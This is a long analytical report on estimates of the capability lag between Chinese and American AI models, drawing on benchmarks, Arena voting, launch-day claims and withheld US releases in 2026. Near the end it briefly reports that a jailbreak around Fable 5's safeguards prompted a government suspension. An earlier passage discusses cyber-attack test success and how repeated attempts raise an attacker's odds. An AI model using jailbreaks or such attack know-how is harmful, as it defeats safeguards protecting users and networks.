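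In CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 came out about 12 weeks after GPT-5.5 and scored nine points lower, so on this test it was at least 12 weeks behind, well beyond the 30 to 60 day range. Scores from the two reports aren't exactly comparable, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the first and 24% in the second, but a three-point change would not close the gap.

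The much larger gap to the 76% average is mostly due to how fast American models were improving. Mythos Preview, the best model in CAISI's earlier report, scored only 57%.

CAISI had also evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, when it was the most capable Chinese model. Neither institute appears to have published a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese model in December 2026. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing its weights, so a poor score on a cyber test could reflect that decision more than the general skill of Moonshot's researchers. Cyber skill may be an unusually weak area even for the original Kimi K3, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible cause.

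### How far public and private tests disagree

CAISI's two undisclosed tests are too few to show how much public benchmarks usually mislead. In a broader 2026 comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks, using data collected mostly by Epoch, open-weight models were about four to six months behind closed ones on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. From July 2024 onwards, the results were almost the same for Chinese open-weight models alone.

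The compilers divided each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points. For each step, they measured the time from when the first closed model passed it to when the first open-weight model did. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several steps on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones on January 20, 2025, so each of those steps counts as a data point with a lag of 4.3 months. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the time of R1 and has grown since.

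The sample contains about 110 data points, or six or seven per benchmark over more than three years. There is less evidence than this suggests, because one strong release can pass many steps at once, as R1 did. The estimate of eight to ten months for 2026 must therefore depend on a few recent models. The effect of secrecy is also hard to separate from that of subject matter. All three benchmarks that the compilers class as reasoning tests are private, so open-weight models might do badly on them because they test reasoning rather than because they are private.

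Choosing the data points took a lot of judgement. Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so a closed model may appear to have been first only because nobody tested an earlier one. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, made the initial selection, and the compilers changed it only by adding back some points that had been rejected.

Several other problems could make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and closed models may have gained from earlier exposure to the ARC puzzles. Evaluators who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where small faults can lower the scores. CAISI avoided that by hosting the models itself. Private benchmarks could also understate the lag, because developers can train on tasks that resemble them. The compilers suspect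 that the lag in real work is even longer.

A reader asked why Kimi K2.5 appeared to be ten months behind on one test when closed models only about six months older had scored higher. The compilers replied that their method records the age of every gap a model closes. When an open-weight model makes a big jump, the average lag includes steps that closed models had passed long before, so it can be longer than the lag at the model's best score.

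DeepSeek V4 Pro's 46% on ARC-AGI-2, for example, would have passed several steps. Closed models passed the highest of these five months before it, in November 2025, and the lowest eight or nine months before it. The compilers left this score out because CAISI ran the puzzles differently from the ARC Prize Foundation, but they agreed that results like it could change their estimate. By the report's definition of lag, five months is the better figure for this test.

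### Fresh runs on public questions

For *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis ran most of the tests itself, but used public benchmarks. It divided the history of language models into three eras, because a test that is hard in one era is trivial in the next. For each era, it chose a few typical benchmarks, scaled the results on each so that the best was 100, and averaged the scores. It then measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era.

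In the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to catch up. In the current era of agents, tests cover programming, web research and office work. Cloutier and colleagues date the start of this era to Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, a stronger model from the same period.

They conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era. Three eras are little evidence for such a trend, and the result depends on which model is chosen to start an era. If the current era starts with GPT-5.2, the time falls from 8.5 months to six, well short of a halving.

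The most striking result from Cloutier and colleagues is that Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, which was released only 37 days earlier. This is the best independent test evidence for a lag of 30 to 60 days. But they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, and explain that developers can easily raise their scores on public benchmarks by training on close imitations of the tasks. They chose newer tests to limit memorisation, though newer tests give less protection against training on imitations.

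### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's last published result for a Chinese model appears to be for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on November 6, 2025. Its horizon was 58 minutes, about the same as that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, so it was more than eight months behind. METR introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, and its results on them include no Chinese model, according to *louismegatron's shortform*. METR's figures therefore can't show whether the lag has changed since 2025.

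Using the older results, louismegatron argues that Chinese models could match the best American ones by trying each task twice, and would still cost less. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a model that succeeds 30% of the time would reach 51% with two tries. The formula holds only if the tries are independent, but a model that lacks a necessary skill will probably fail both times. Someone also has to work out which attempt was correct.

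The argument is stronger for cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually tell when one has worked. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who ran it ten times would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. Real defenders might notice the failed attempts, which carry no penalty in the simulated network.

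## Launch-day comparisons and user votes: the case of Kimi K3

Independent testers need days or weeks to examine a new model, but the first news reports appear within hours of its launch. These reports rely on the developer's own scores, users' votes and a few quick outside tests. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, some news outlets reported, based on such evidence, that the American lead had shrunk to weeks or disappeared.

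The estimate that Kimi K3 trailed American models by weeks is based on release dates. K3 appeared 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5 and 49 days after its Opus 4.8. Either interval measures the lag only if K3 matched that model and no older American model had already reached the same level. If K3 was better than Opus 4.8 but worse than Fable 5, the lag was between 37 and 49 days, depending on how it is counted.

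### Moonshot's own scores

In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI acknowledges that the model's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that users will notice the difference. By Moonshot's own account, K3 did not match the model released 37 days earlier.

The scores in the post were more favorable to K3. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot reported at launch, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But counting wins treats a lead of a tenth of a point the same as a lead of ten points. A longer table in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, published later with the model's weights, shows K3 ahead of Fable 5 by 34.8 to 34.7 on spreadsheet work and by 88.3 to 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. Fable 5 was ahead by almost ten points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

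Moonshot also chose the tests. Twenty-four of the original 35 covered images or work as an agent, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or advanced mathematics. The longer table includes a physics test, on which K3 scored 23.4, Fable 5 28.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3.

Moonshot often tested K3 with its own coding software, but tested the American models with their makers' software or copied their scores from elsewhere. These differences probably mattered little, because on one coding test K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's software and 67.3 with another program, mini-SWE-agent.

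Anthropic's safeguards may have mattered more. On some tasks Fable 5 "falls back", apparently to a less capable model. This happened on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, where K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35. If Fable 5 failed one in five of the affected tasks because of the fallbacks, that accounts for the whole difference. Moonshot disclosed the fallbacks. Customers would run into them too, so the lower score may be a fair measure of the product on sale, but it understates how capable a model Anthropic had built.

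News coverage left out some of Moonshot's caution. Fortune (2026) reported the company as claiming that K3 "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot had written this only about a four-task test in which the models sped up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on AI chips.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

K3's most widely reported success was first place in a ranking of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see. Arena, the company behind the ranking, bases it on users' votes rather than marking answers right or wrong. A user asks for an app, two models each build one, and the user tries both and votes for the better one before seeing the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes by people who already know the names don't count towards the ranking, so a famous brand gets no direct advantage.

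Arena then applies the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for turning paired comparisons into ratings. It looks for the ratings that best fit all the votes at once, which takes into account how strong each model's opponents were. On the Elo scale familiar from chess, the formula is:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

K3's rating at launch was 1,679, against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula, the 48-point lead over Fable 5 means that voters would prefer K3's app about 57 times in 100, though The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* calls the margin wide. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* reports a larger gap, with voters preferring K3 about 76% of the time and the two American models about 58%. These figures appear to be averages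 over all the opponents each model faced, so they don't show how often voters preferred K3 to Fable 5.

Voters reward more than capability. *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, from LMArena (now Arena), lists design, taste and aesthetics among the things they judge, along with whether the app works, how easy it is to use and how closely it follows the request. A good-looking app can therefore beat a better-engineered one. Voters can open the code, but someone who spends a few minutes with an app is unlikely to find a security hole. Arena can adjust its ratings statistically for some features of style, but it can't remove the effect of good design from a front-end ranking, because design is part of front-end work.

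Developers can also enter unreleased models in Arena under codenames to see how users respond. A company that tests many versions and releases the favourite will end up with a model that suits Arena's voters, perhaps more than it suits anyone else. American companies can do this too, so it doesn't explain why K3 came first. Arena earns its money selling evaluations to model developers and other businesses.

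In Arena's general text ranking, K3 came ninth, up from 38th for its predecessor. It tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and finished ahead of the standard version of Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 ranked first only in front-end coding, but the day after the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that an Arena benchmark had K3 as the best model currently available.

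### Five lags for one model

In user votes on front-end work, K3 had no lag, since no American model had reached its rating. Other tests produced very different results. Artificial Analysis ran K3 on its own index within a day and placed it third with 57 points, behind Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The Decoder reported that these results largely confirmed Moonshot's own, although K3 made up facts more often than its predecessor.

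K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on that index, so scaling01 calculates a lag of 37 to 49 days (1.2 to 1.6 months), the time between the launches. This measured lag is within the 30 to 60 day range, but agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong, make up 58% of the index.

K3 was further behind on Epoch's ECI, which covers more subjects. Scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the results available that week. This puts K3 between two OpenAI models from February and March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The 90% interval for the score is 153.9 to 158.2. At the top of that interval, the public model just above K3 would be GPT-5.5 Pro, released 84 days before it, and at the bottom K3 would be about seven months behind.

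Mathematics was the weakest of these subjects. K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, while some American models solved close to 90%. K3 even trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The British and American governments also found a large gap in their first cyber tests of K3.

The researcher Sebastian Raschka provides a fifth estimate, using a fixed version of the Artificial Analysis index so that changes in the tests can't distort his comparisons. For each open-weight model, he looks for a closed model that already had an equal or higher score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work, puts K3's lag at 95 days. He counts to the day the weights came out, which Moonshot had promised for July 27. Counting to the announcement instead gives 84 days, with the lag starting on the same April date as GPT-5.5 Pro.

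| Comparison | K3's position | Lag on July 16, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | First | None |
| Artificial Analysis index, July version | Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 37 to 49 days |
| Artificial Analysis index, fixed version | Level with or below a closed model from April 23 | 84 days |
| ECI, preliminary | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, hardest problems | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |

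Scaling01 also drew trend lines through each country's best models, which reduces the effect of individual launch dates. The lines were 2.9 months apart on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months apart on the ECI. Both gaps are longer than the lags for K3 alone, as expected on the day a strong new Chinese model comes out.

### K3 and its successor in the autumn

By mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Rank depends on how many models score higher, so one company can push a rival down several places by releasing several models. Still, K3's third place in July did not mark a lasting tie with the leaders. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, did not retake the top places for China.

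Moonshot came closer on October 23 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model entered the index in fourth place with 55 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The original K3 had only 44 points by then, because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests since July.

K3 scored 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the newer tests, although it had scored 88% on version 2.1 and tied with the best American models. Version 2.1 was easier and left little room for a difference between them. K3.1 Pro scored 67% on version 4.0, three points more than Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, so Moonshot improved greatly at this kind of work in three months. Its progress in science was smaller. K3.1 Pro scored 38 on a scientific computing test in Moonshot's own table, compared with 63 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and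 68 for Astra.

On Raschka's fixed index, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on September 1. The lag was 52 days when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro and 64 days when it released the weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better Chinese model had come out. By this measure, the 30 to 60 day claim was correct on announcement day but no longer correct a month later.

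Tom's Hardware reported that K3.1 Pro's score on the current Artificial Analysis index had dropped to 47 by late November, partly because of added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Early enthusiasm for K3.1 Pro may be even less reliable than usual, because users on X alleged that paid influencers had promoted it.

### The claim that America's lead was gone

Axios opened its article on K3 with the words "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." Its main evidence was the two Arena rankings and the price. It warned that tougher safety rules could slow American laboratories "just as China accelerates". Axios also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building newer systems that could restore some of the lead, which happened within weeks.

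According to Fortune, many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come this close to the best American ones for another six months. Elon Musk had suggested that it might happen by early 2027. K3 was good evidence that these forecasts put the date too late, but a six-month error in a forecast doesn't make the lag itself six months shorter.

Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time". The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which disclosed that its owner, Alibaba, had just presented one of the new Chinese models. It also quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

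David Sacks used the launch to argue against pre-release review. He complained on X about politicians "pushing for new federal agencies to pre-approve frontier models" and added, "This is how you lose the AI race." *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*, Duncan's analysis in the Washington Post, quotes the post.

K3's dates offer a rough check on his warning. Suppose every American model had waited 60 days for review and Moonshot had kept to its schedule. Opus 4.8 would have come out on July 27, Fable 5 on August 8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on September 7. K3 would then have been the best public model on the Artificial Analysis index for just over three weeks. That is a real drawback, and supporters of review should admit it. On the ECI, however, K3 would never have led, judging by the preliminary score, because GPT-5.4 Pro would have been out since early May. Anthropic's own staff could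 also have used Fable 5 the whole time.

Experts told Duncan that the top American systems still seemed to lead in raw power, and that the United States had a decisive advantage in chips and data centres. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers so that it could keep serving existing ones. A company with so little spare capacity can't win many American customers, however well its model scores, although others can run the model themselves once they have the weights. Scaling01 added that the public comparison overstated K3's standing, because American companies were holding back stronger models that summer.

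In September, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at Johns Hopkins University, still described the gap as "narrow and fragile". Qian disagrees less with any one figure than with the general mood that China is catching up or about to win. She notes that people kept describing China this way over the past year, while evaluations consistently found Chinese models behind. She thinks many of these people have not got over the shock of DeepSeek's R1 release in January 2025.

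## Why the estimates differ, and how far to trust them

Most recent estimates put Chinese models between three and ten months behind American ones. The table gives the latest figure from each method, including a visual-reasoning test from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The last column shows whether each figure probably overstates or understates the gap in general capability, or in cyber skills where the test covers only those.

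| Method | Latest lag | Date | What it covers | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User votes on front-end coding | None | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Much too short |
| Artificial Analysis index, Raschka's fixed version | 93 days | December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Too short |
| Epoch AI's ECI, generous rule | 4 months | January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | Too short |
| Epoch AI's ECI, strict rule | 6 months | January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | Slightly too short |
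| CAISI's mixed tests | About 6 months | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Unclear |
| 80,000 Hours, dozens of tests | 6.5 months | Late 2026 | Best Chinese models | Slightly too short |
| Epoch AI's ECI, long-run average | 7 months | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese models | Too long for 2026, because it includes the wait to match GPT-4 |
| AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Slightly too long |
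| Epoch AI's Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months | October 16, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Unclear |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test | About 7 months | September 23, 2026 | Open-weight models | Unclear, since it tests one narrow skill |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 2026 | Open-weight models | Possibly too long |

### Leaked questions and easy tests

Training on public test questions, or on close imitations of them, shortens the measured lag only if Chinese developers do it more than American ones. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers, who at the frontier are mostly Chinese, work harder to raise their public scores. The lag is about four months longer on private tests than on public ones, so four months is a rough upper limit for the effect.

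Other causes probably account for some of those four months. The first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky run. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances at a lucky run, which makes the lag look longer than it is.

Private tests also require trust in whoever runs them. In *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, an online discussion of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, one commenter thinks DeepSeek is probably just tuned for public tests, but also offers a less charitable reading, in which the US government finds American models best on tests that only it can run. Evaluators can tilt the result if they overlook more software faults when testing some models than others, and the commenter would not be surprised if Chinese evaluators reached the opposite conclusion. This is a fair worry about any single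 undisclosed test, but it's less convincing as an explanation for the whole lag, because the British institute and private researchers also found Chinese models months behind.

Tests that are too easy also make the lag look shorter, because a new Chinese model can tie with an American one that came out a few weeks earlier, as Kimi K3 did on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench. Even new tests don't stay hard for long. The top score on Epoch's furniture test, in which models reason about 60 photos from three furniture builds, rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

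A test can also be too hard for the models being ranked. yaroslavvb used the Artificial Analysis tests of June 2026 for every model since 2023, and the oldest models scored so low that their order is unreliable. The resulting lag estimates are therefore less reliable for 2023 than for 2026, and could be too long or too short.

### The choice of skills

Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding, so indexes that weight coding heavily, such as the Artificial Analysis index, will show a shorter lag.

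scaling01's essay on K3 allows a rough estimate of what this is worth. Scores on the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI are closely related, so scaling01 fitted a curve that predicts one from the other. K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index implied an ECI score of 158.3. When the first individual test results came in, they gave only 155.5. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, the missing 2.8 points are worth about 73 days. The difference is within the prediction's margin of error, so it could be chance, but it is what one would expect from a model that is better at coding than at other things.

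Giving coding extra weight understates the lag in general capability, but it may be appropriate for someone who fears that China will automate AI research first. K3 was about level with Fable 5 at writing kernels for AI chips, and scaling01 points out that researchers need fast kernels to try new ideas cheaply. A cyber test is better than either index for judging a bill about cyber threats. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

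### When two models count as equal

Test scores are uncertain, so anyone who calculates a lag has to decide how close two models' scores must be to count as level. In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. For early 2026, the estimated lag was either four or six months, depending on how close the scores had to be.

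Over many comparisons, these rules underestimate the lag because they settle every doubtful case in favour of the Chinese model. Ignoring a one-point difference is reasonable, since it may be noise, but requiring the Chinese model to score higher is less biased, because luck can then help either side.

scaling01's trend lines avoid the problem and treat both countries alike, but they would hide a real breakthrough until several more models had confirmed it. A line's slope can also depend heavily on a single model. Anthropic's scores rise by 25 points a year if the line includes Mythos Preview, whose ECI score scaling01 had to estimate, and by 18 if it doesn't.

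### Effort settings and budgets

Many models can be set to reason for a longer or shorter time before they answer, and Epoch AI's scores from October 2025 list these settings separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 without extended reasoning and 142.4 when it could use up to 32,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) to reason. At 14 points a year, that difference equals nearly four months of progress. More reasoning doesn't always raise the score. GPT-5 scored 150.0 at medium effort and 148.5 at high effort. That difference is probably noise, but it equals about 40 days of progress.

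Epoch's later editions give all settings of a model the same score, which removes the most obvious mismatch. Other estimates will understate the lag if the American model is tested at the worse setting, and overstate it if the Chinese model is. A developer's own tables are more likely to favour its model. Independent testers may accidentally understate how well Chinese models perform, since they often use versions hosted by other companies and spend little time trying to get the best results from them.

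The amount of text a model may use seems to matter less in cyber tests. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its 70 short tasks, then 50 million per task on a set of 96. The two Chinese models matched the same American ones under both limits.

Models given the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. A buyer with a fixed budget may therefore find that Chinese models lag by less than the tests suggest, at least on tasks where repeated attempts help. scaling01 makes the opposite point about K3, arguing that it reasons less efficiently than the American models and that benchmarks hide this weakness when they ignore the number of tokens.

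### Unreleased American models

Public comparisons leave out models that only a developer's own staff can use. Epoch AI says its estimates may be too low because the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

However, a secret American model doesn't change every measure of the lag. If K3 matches an American model from February, that lag is measured from February, even if a laboratory has a much better model. The lag between the two countries' in-house models is longer than the public lag only if American companies waited longer than Chinese ones before releasing models of the same level. ChinaTalk's two-month adjustment is an estimate of this difference. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could account for about a month.

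Mythos Preview shows how long the public can wait for a model that a company already uses internally. Anthropic's staff had it from February 24, 2026, according to the company's documentation, and Anthropic announced it 42 days later, on April 7. The public got a model of about the same level, Fable 5, on June 9. That was 105 days after February 24, although the version that staff first used may not have been as good as the one Anthropic announced. Any unreleased Chinese models would cause an error in the opposite direction.

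### Why the lag rises and falls

The lag grows by a day each day and drops suddenly when a better Chinese model comes out, so a graph of it over time looks like the teeth of a saw. An American launch immediately widens the score gap, while the lag keeps growing as before. If a Chinese model was level with the best American one, the lag starts to grow again from zero when the new American model launches.

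The table shows this for April 2026, using the scores Epoch AI published in May. For the strict lag, a Chinese model must score at least as high as the American one. In the other column, scores within one point count as equal.

| Date | Launch | Score gap | Strict lag | Lag with one-point rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | GLM-5.1 (Chinese), 149.94 | 7.79 points | 243 days | 140 days |
| April 19 | None | 7.79 points | 255 days | 152 days |
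| April 20 | Kimi K2.6 (Chinese), 151.60 | 6.13 points | 153 days | 153 days |
| April 23 | GPT-5.5 Pro (American), 159.35 | 7.75 points | 156 days | 156 days |

Under the strict rule, Moonshot's launch of Kimi K2.6 cut the lag by 102 days. Before that, GLM-5.1 had been only 0.06 points short of GPT-5, so it counted as behind a model that was eight months old. Under the one-point rule, GLM-5.1 had already caught up with GPT-5, and the launch of Kimi K2.6 did not change the lag.

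Because of this pattern, the lag can be a few weeks on a launch day and still average several months. The average is roughly the lag on launch day plus half the time until the next Chinese record. On Raschka's fixed index, the lag was 52 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. K3 and K3.1 Pro came out 99 days apart. If every Chinese record began with a 52-day lag and stood for 99 days, the lag would grow from 52 to 151 days before each new record and average about 100.

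More frequent launches would bring the average down. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said it had kept the same base model and got all the improvement from further training. Chinese developers can therefore sometimes set a new record without training a new base model.

American developers' positions swing in the same way. Measured against the ECI's trend line, Google DeepMind was 7.2 months behind the frontier at one point in May 2024 and 0.6 months ahead of it at another. The second figure alone would not show that Google had taken a lasting lead.

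### Looking back and looking forward

The lags discussed so far mostly measure how old an American model is when China matches it. scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the forward-looking lag, which is how long China will take to match today's best American model.

The forward-looking and backward-looking lags can differ a lot. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 beat it 256 days later. The forward-looking lag in August 2025 was therefore 256 days, though nobody could know that yet. When Kimi K2.6 came out, its backward-looking lag was only 153 days.

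How long Chinese models will take to match a current model can only be forecast. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated when they would reach the level of Mythos Preview, which the essay puts at 161 on the ECI.

| Trend line | Date it reaches 161 | Months after April 7 | 90% range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leading Chinese models | March 7, 2027 | 11 | 8.7 to 14.4 |
| Moonshot only | December 23, 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1 to 10.6 |
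| Z.ai only | December 31, 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6 to 12.5 |

A rough check puts Moonshot's date in early December. K3's preliminary score was 5.5 points short of 161, and at Moonshot's trend of 13.8 points a year, gaining those points would take about 145 days from July 16.

The forecasts may have been too pessimistic about China. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 in October, and Fable 5.1 is presumably at least as good as Mythos Preview. If that result holds for general capability, China needed about six and a half months to match Mythos Preview, slightly less than the low end of every range in the table. But Raschka's index weights coding heavily and isn't the ECI, so we can't tell from it whether the forecasts were wrong.

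The forward-looking lag is more relevant to a release delay, because a review would hold back the newest American model rather than the older one that China has just matched. Fable 5 reached the public on June 9, and the table's central dates for a Chinese model of Mythos Preview's level fall 6.5 to 9 months later. If a 60-day review had held Fable 5 until August 8 and the Chinese schedule had stayed the same, Fable 5 would still have been on sale for 4.5 to 7 months before that Chinese model appeared.

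The long-term forecasts are much less reliable. The trend lines in scaling01's essay, which use data from the same week, show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. The essay therefore supports opposite predictions about who will be ahead in 2028.

Both kinds of lag also depend on American developers carrying on as before. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the most important question is what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. China's progress comes partly from its own chips, researchers and data, and partly from American chips and models, and no measurement of the present lag can separate the two.

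### Could the lag be 30 to 60 days?

At the ECI's recent pace of 14 to 15 points a year, 30 to 60 days of American progress amounts to about 1.2 to 2.5 points. Epoch AI's revisions to a model's score can be that large. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in the October 2025 edition, 146.8 in Epoch's later comparison of the two countries, and 147.3 in May 2026. The unchanged model gained 3.1 points, or about 81 days of progress. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, lost 1.9 points between the last two of those editions.

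The ECI therefore can't reliably show that one model is 30 or 60 days behind another. It is better at measuring an average over many models and months. From January to May 2026, the average gap between open-weight and closed models was 8 points, and Epoch AI was 90% confident that it was between 7 and 11. Even 7 points is six months of progress at the recent pace. The estimate for 2023 to 2025 was much less certain (0 to 14 points), so it doesn't rule out a lag of 30 to 60 days.

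K3 came closer than that average. Fable 5 scored 160 on the ECI, about 4.5 points more than K3's preliminary score, or nearly four months of progress. If K3's true score was at the top of its 90% range, the gap was 1.8 points, or 47 days. A gap of 47 days is within the claimed range, but the preliminary score would have to be unusually far below the true one. Using release dates instead of converting points still gives a gap of 84 days for the same score.

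A lag of 30 to 60 days does appear between a few pairs of models, soon after the Chinese model launches. K3 trailed Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 by that much on the July version of the Artificial Analysis index, and it trailed Fable 5 by that much in SemiAnalysis's combined scores. K3.1 Pro trailed Fable 5.1 by that much on Raschka's fixed index.

These results are real, but they come from public tests that favour coding and agent work, and they didn't last. K3.1 Pro's lag reached 60 days on October 31, eight days after the announcement. K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index would have passed 60 days between July 27 and August 8 unless a better Chinese model had come out first.

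None of the published averages is as short as the claimed 30 to 60 days. The lowest is Epoch's three to three and a half months for open-weight models from 2023 to 2025, and only the bottom of its 90% range falls within the claimed period. Chinese records are 99 days apart, so for the lag to average even 60 days, each record-setting Chinese model would have to match an American model only about ten days old.

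## What happened when releases were held back

Three times between April and July 2026, the public could not use a finished American frontier model. Anthropic voluntarily withheld Claude Mythos Preview. The Commerce Department then made the company withdraw Claude Fable 5, and the White House pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. These cases come closest to testing the delays that opponents of mandatory review warn about.

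| Model | Public wait | Who decided | Who had access | Main Chinese releases meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 to June 9 (63 days) | Anthropic | Selected companies | Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 12 to July 1 (about 18 days) | Commerce Department | No customers | GLM-5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 to July 9 (13 days) | OpenAI, at the White House's request | About 20 vetted partners | No record-setting model |

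### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave it only to selected companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), Anthropic thought the model was too good at hacking to release broadly and wanted to give organisations time to strengthen their defences.

The wait partly ended on June 9 with the release of Fable 5, the first public version of a Mythos-class model. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Fable 5 passes certain questions, including some on cybersecurity and biology, to the older Opus 4.8.

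This wait lasted 63 days, slightly longer than the maximum review under the Gottheimer bill. Anthropic released another model, Opus 4.8, on May 28, while Mythos Preview was still restricted. From April 23, customers who couldn't get Mythos Preview could buy OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which was well ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, on the ECI. But a mandatory review could have delayed GPT-5.5 Pro too, so this case can't show what happens when all the leading American companies have to wait.

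### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic received the order to withdraw Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related but more restricted model. The company disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check their nationalities. Its other models stayed available.

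Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government's letter gave no details, so most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down.

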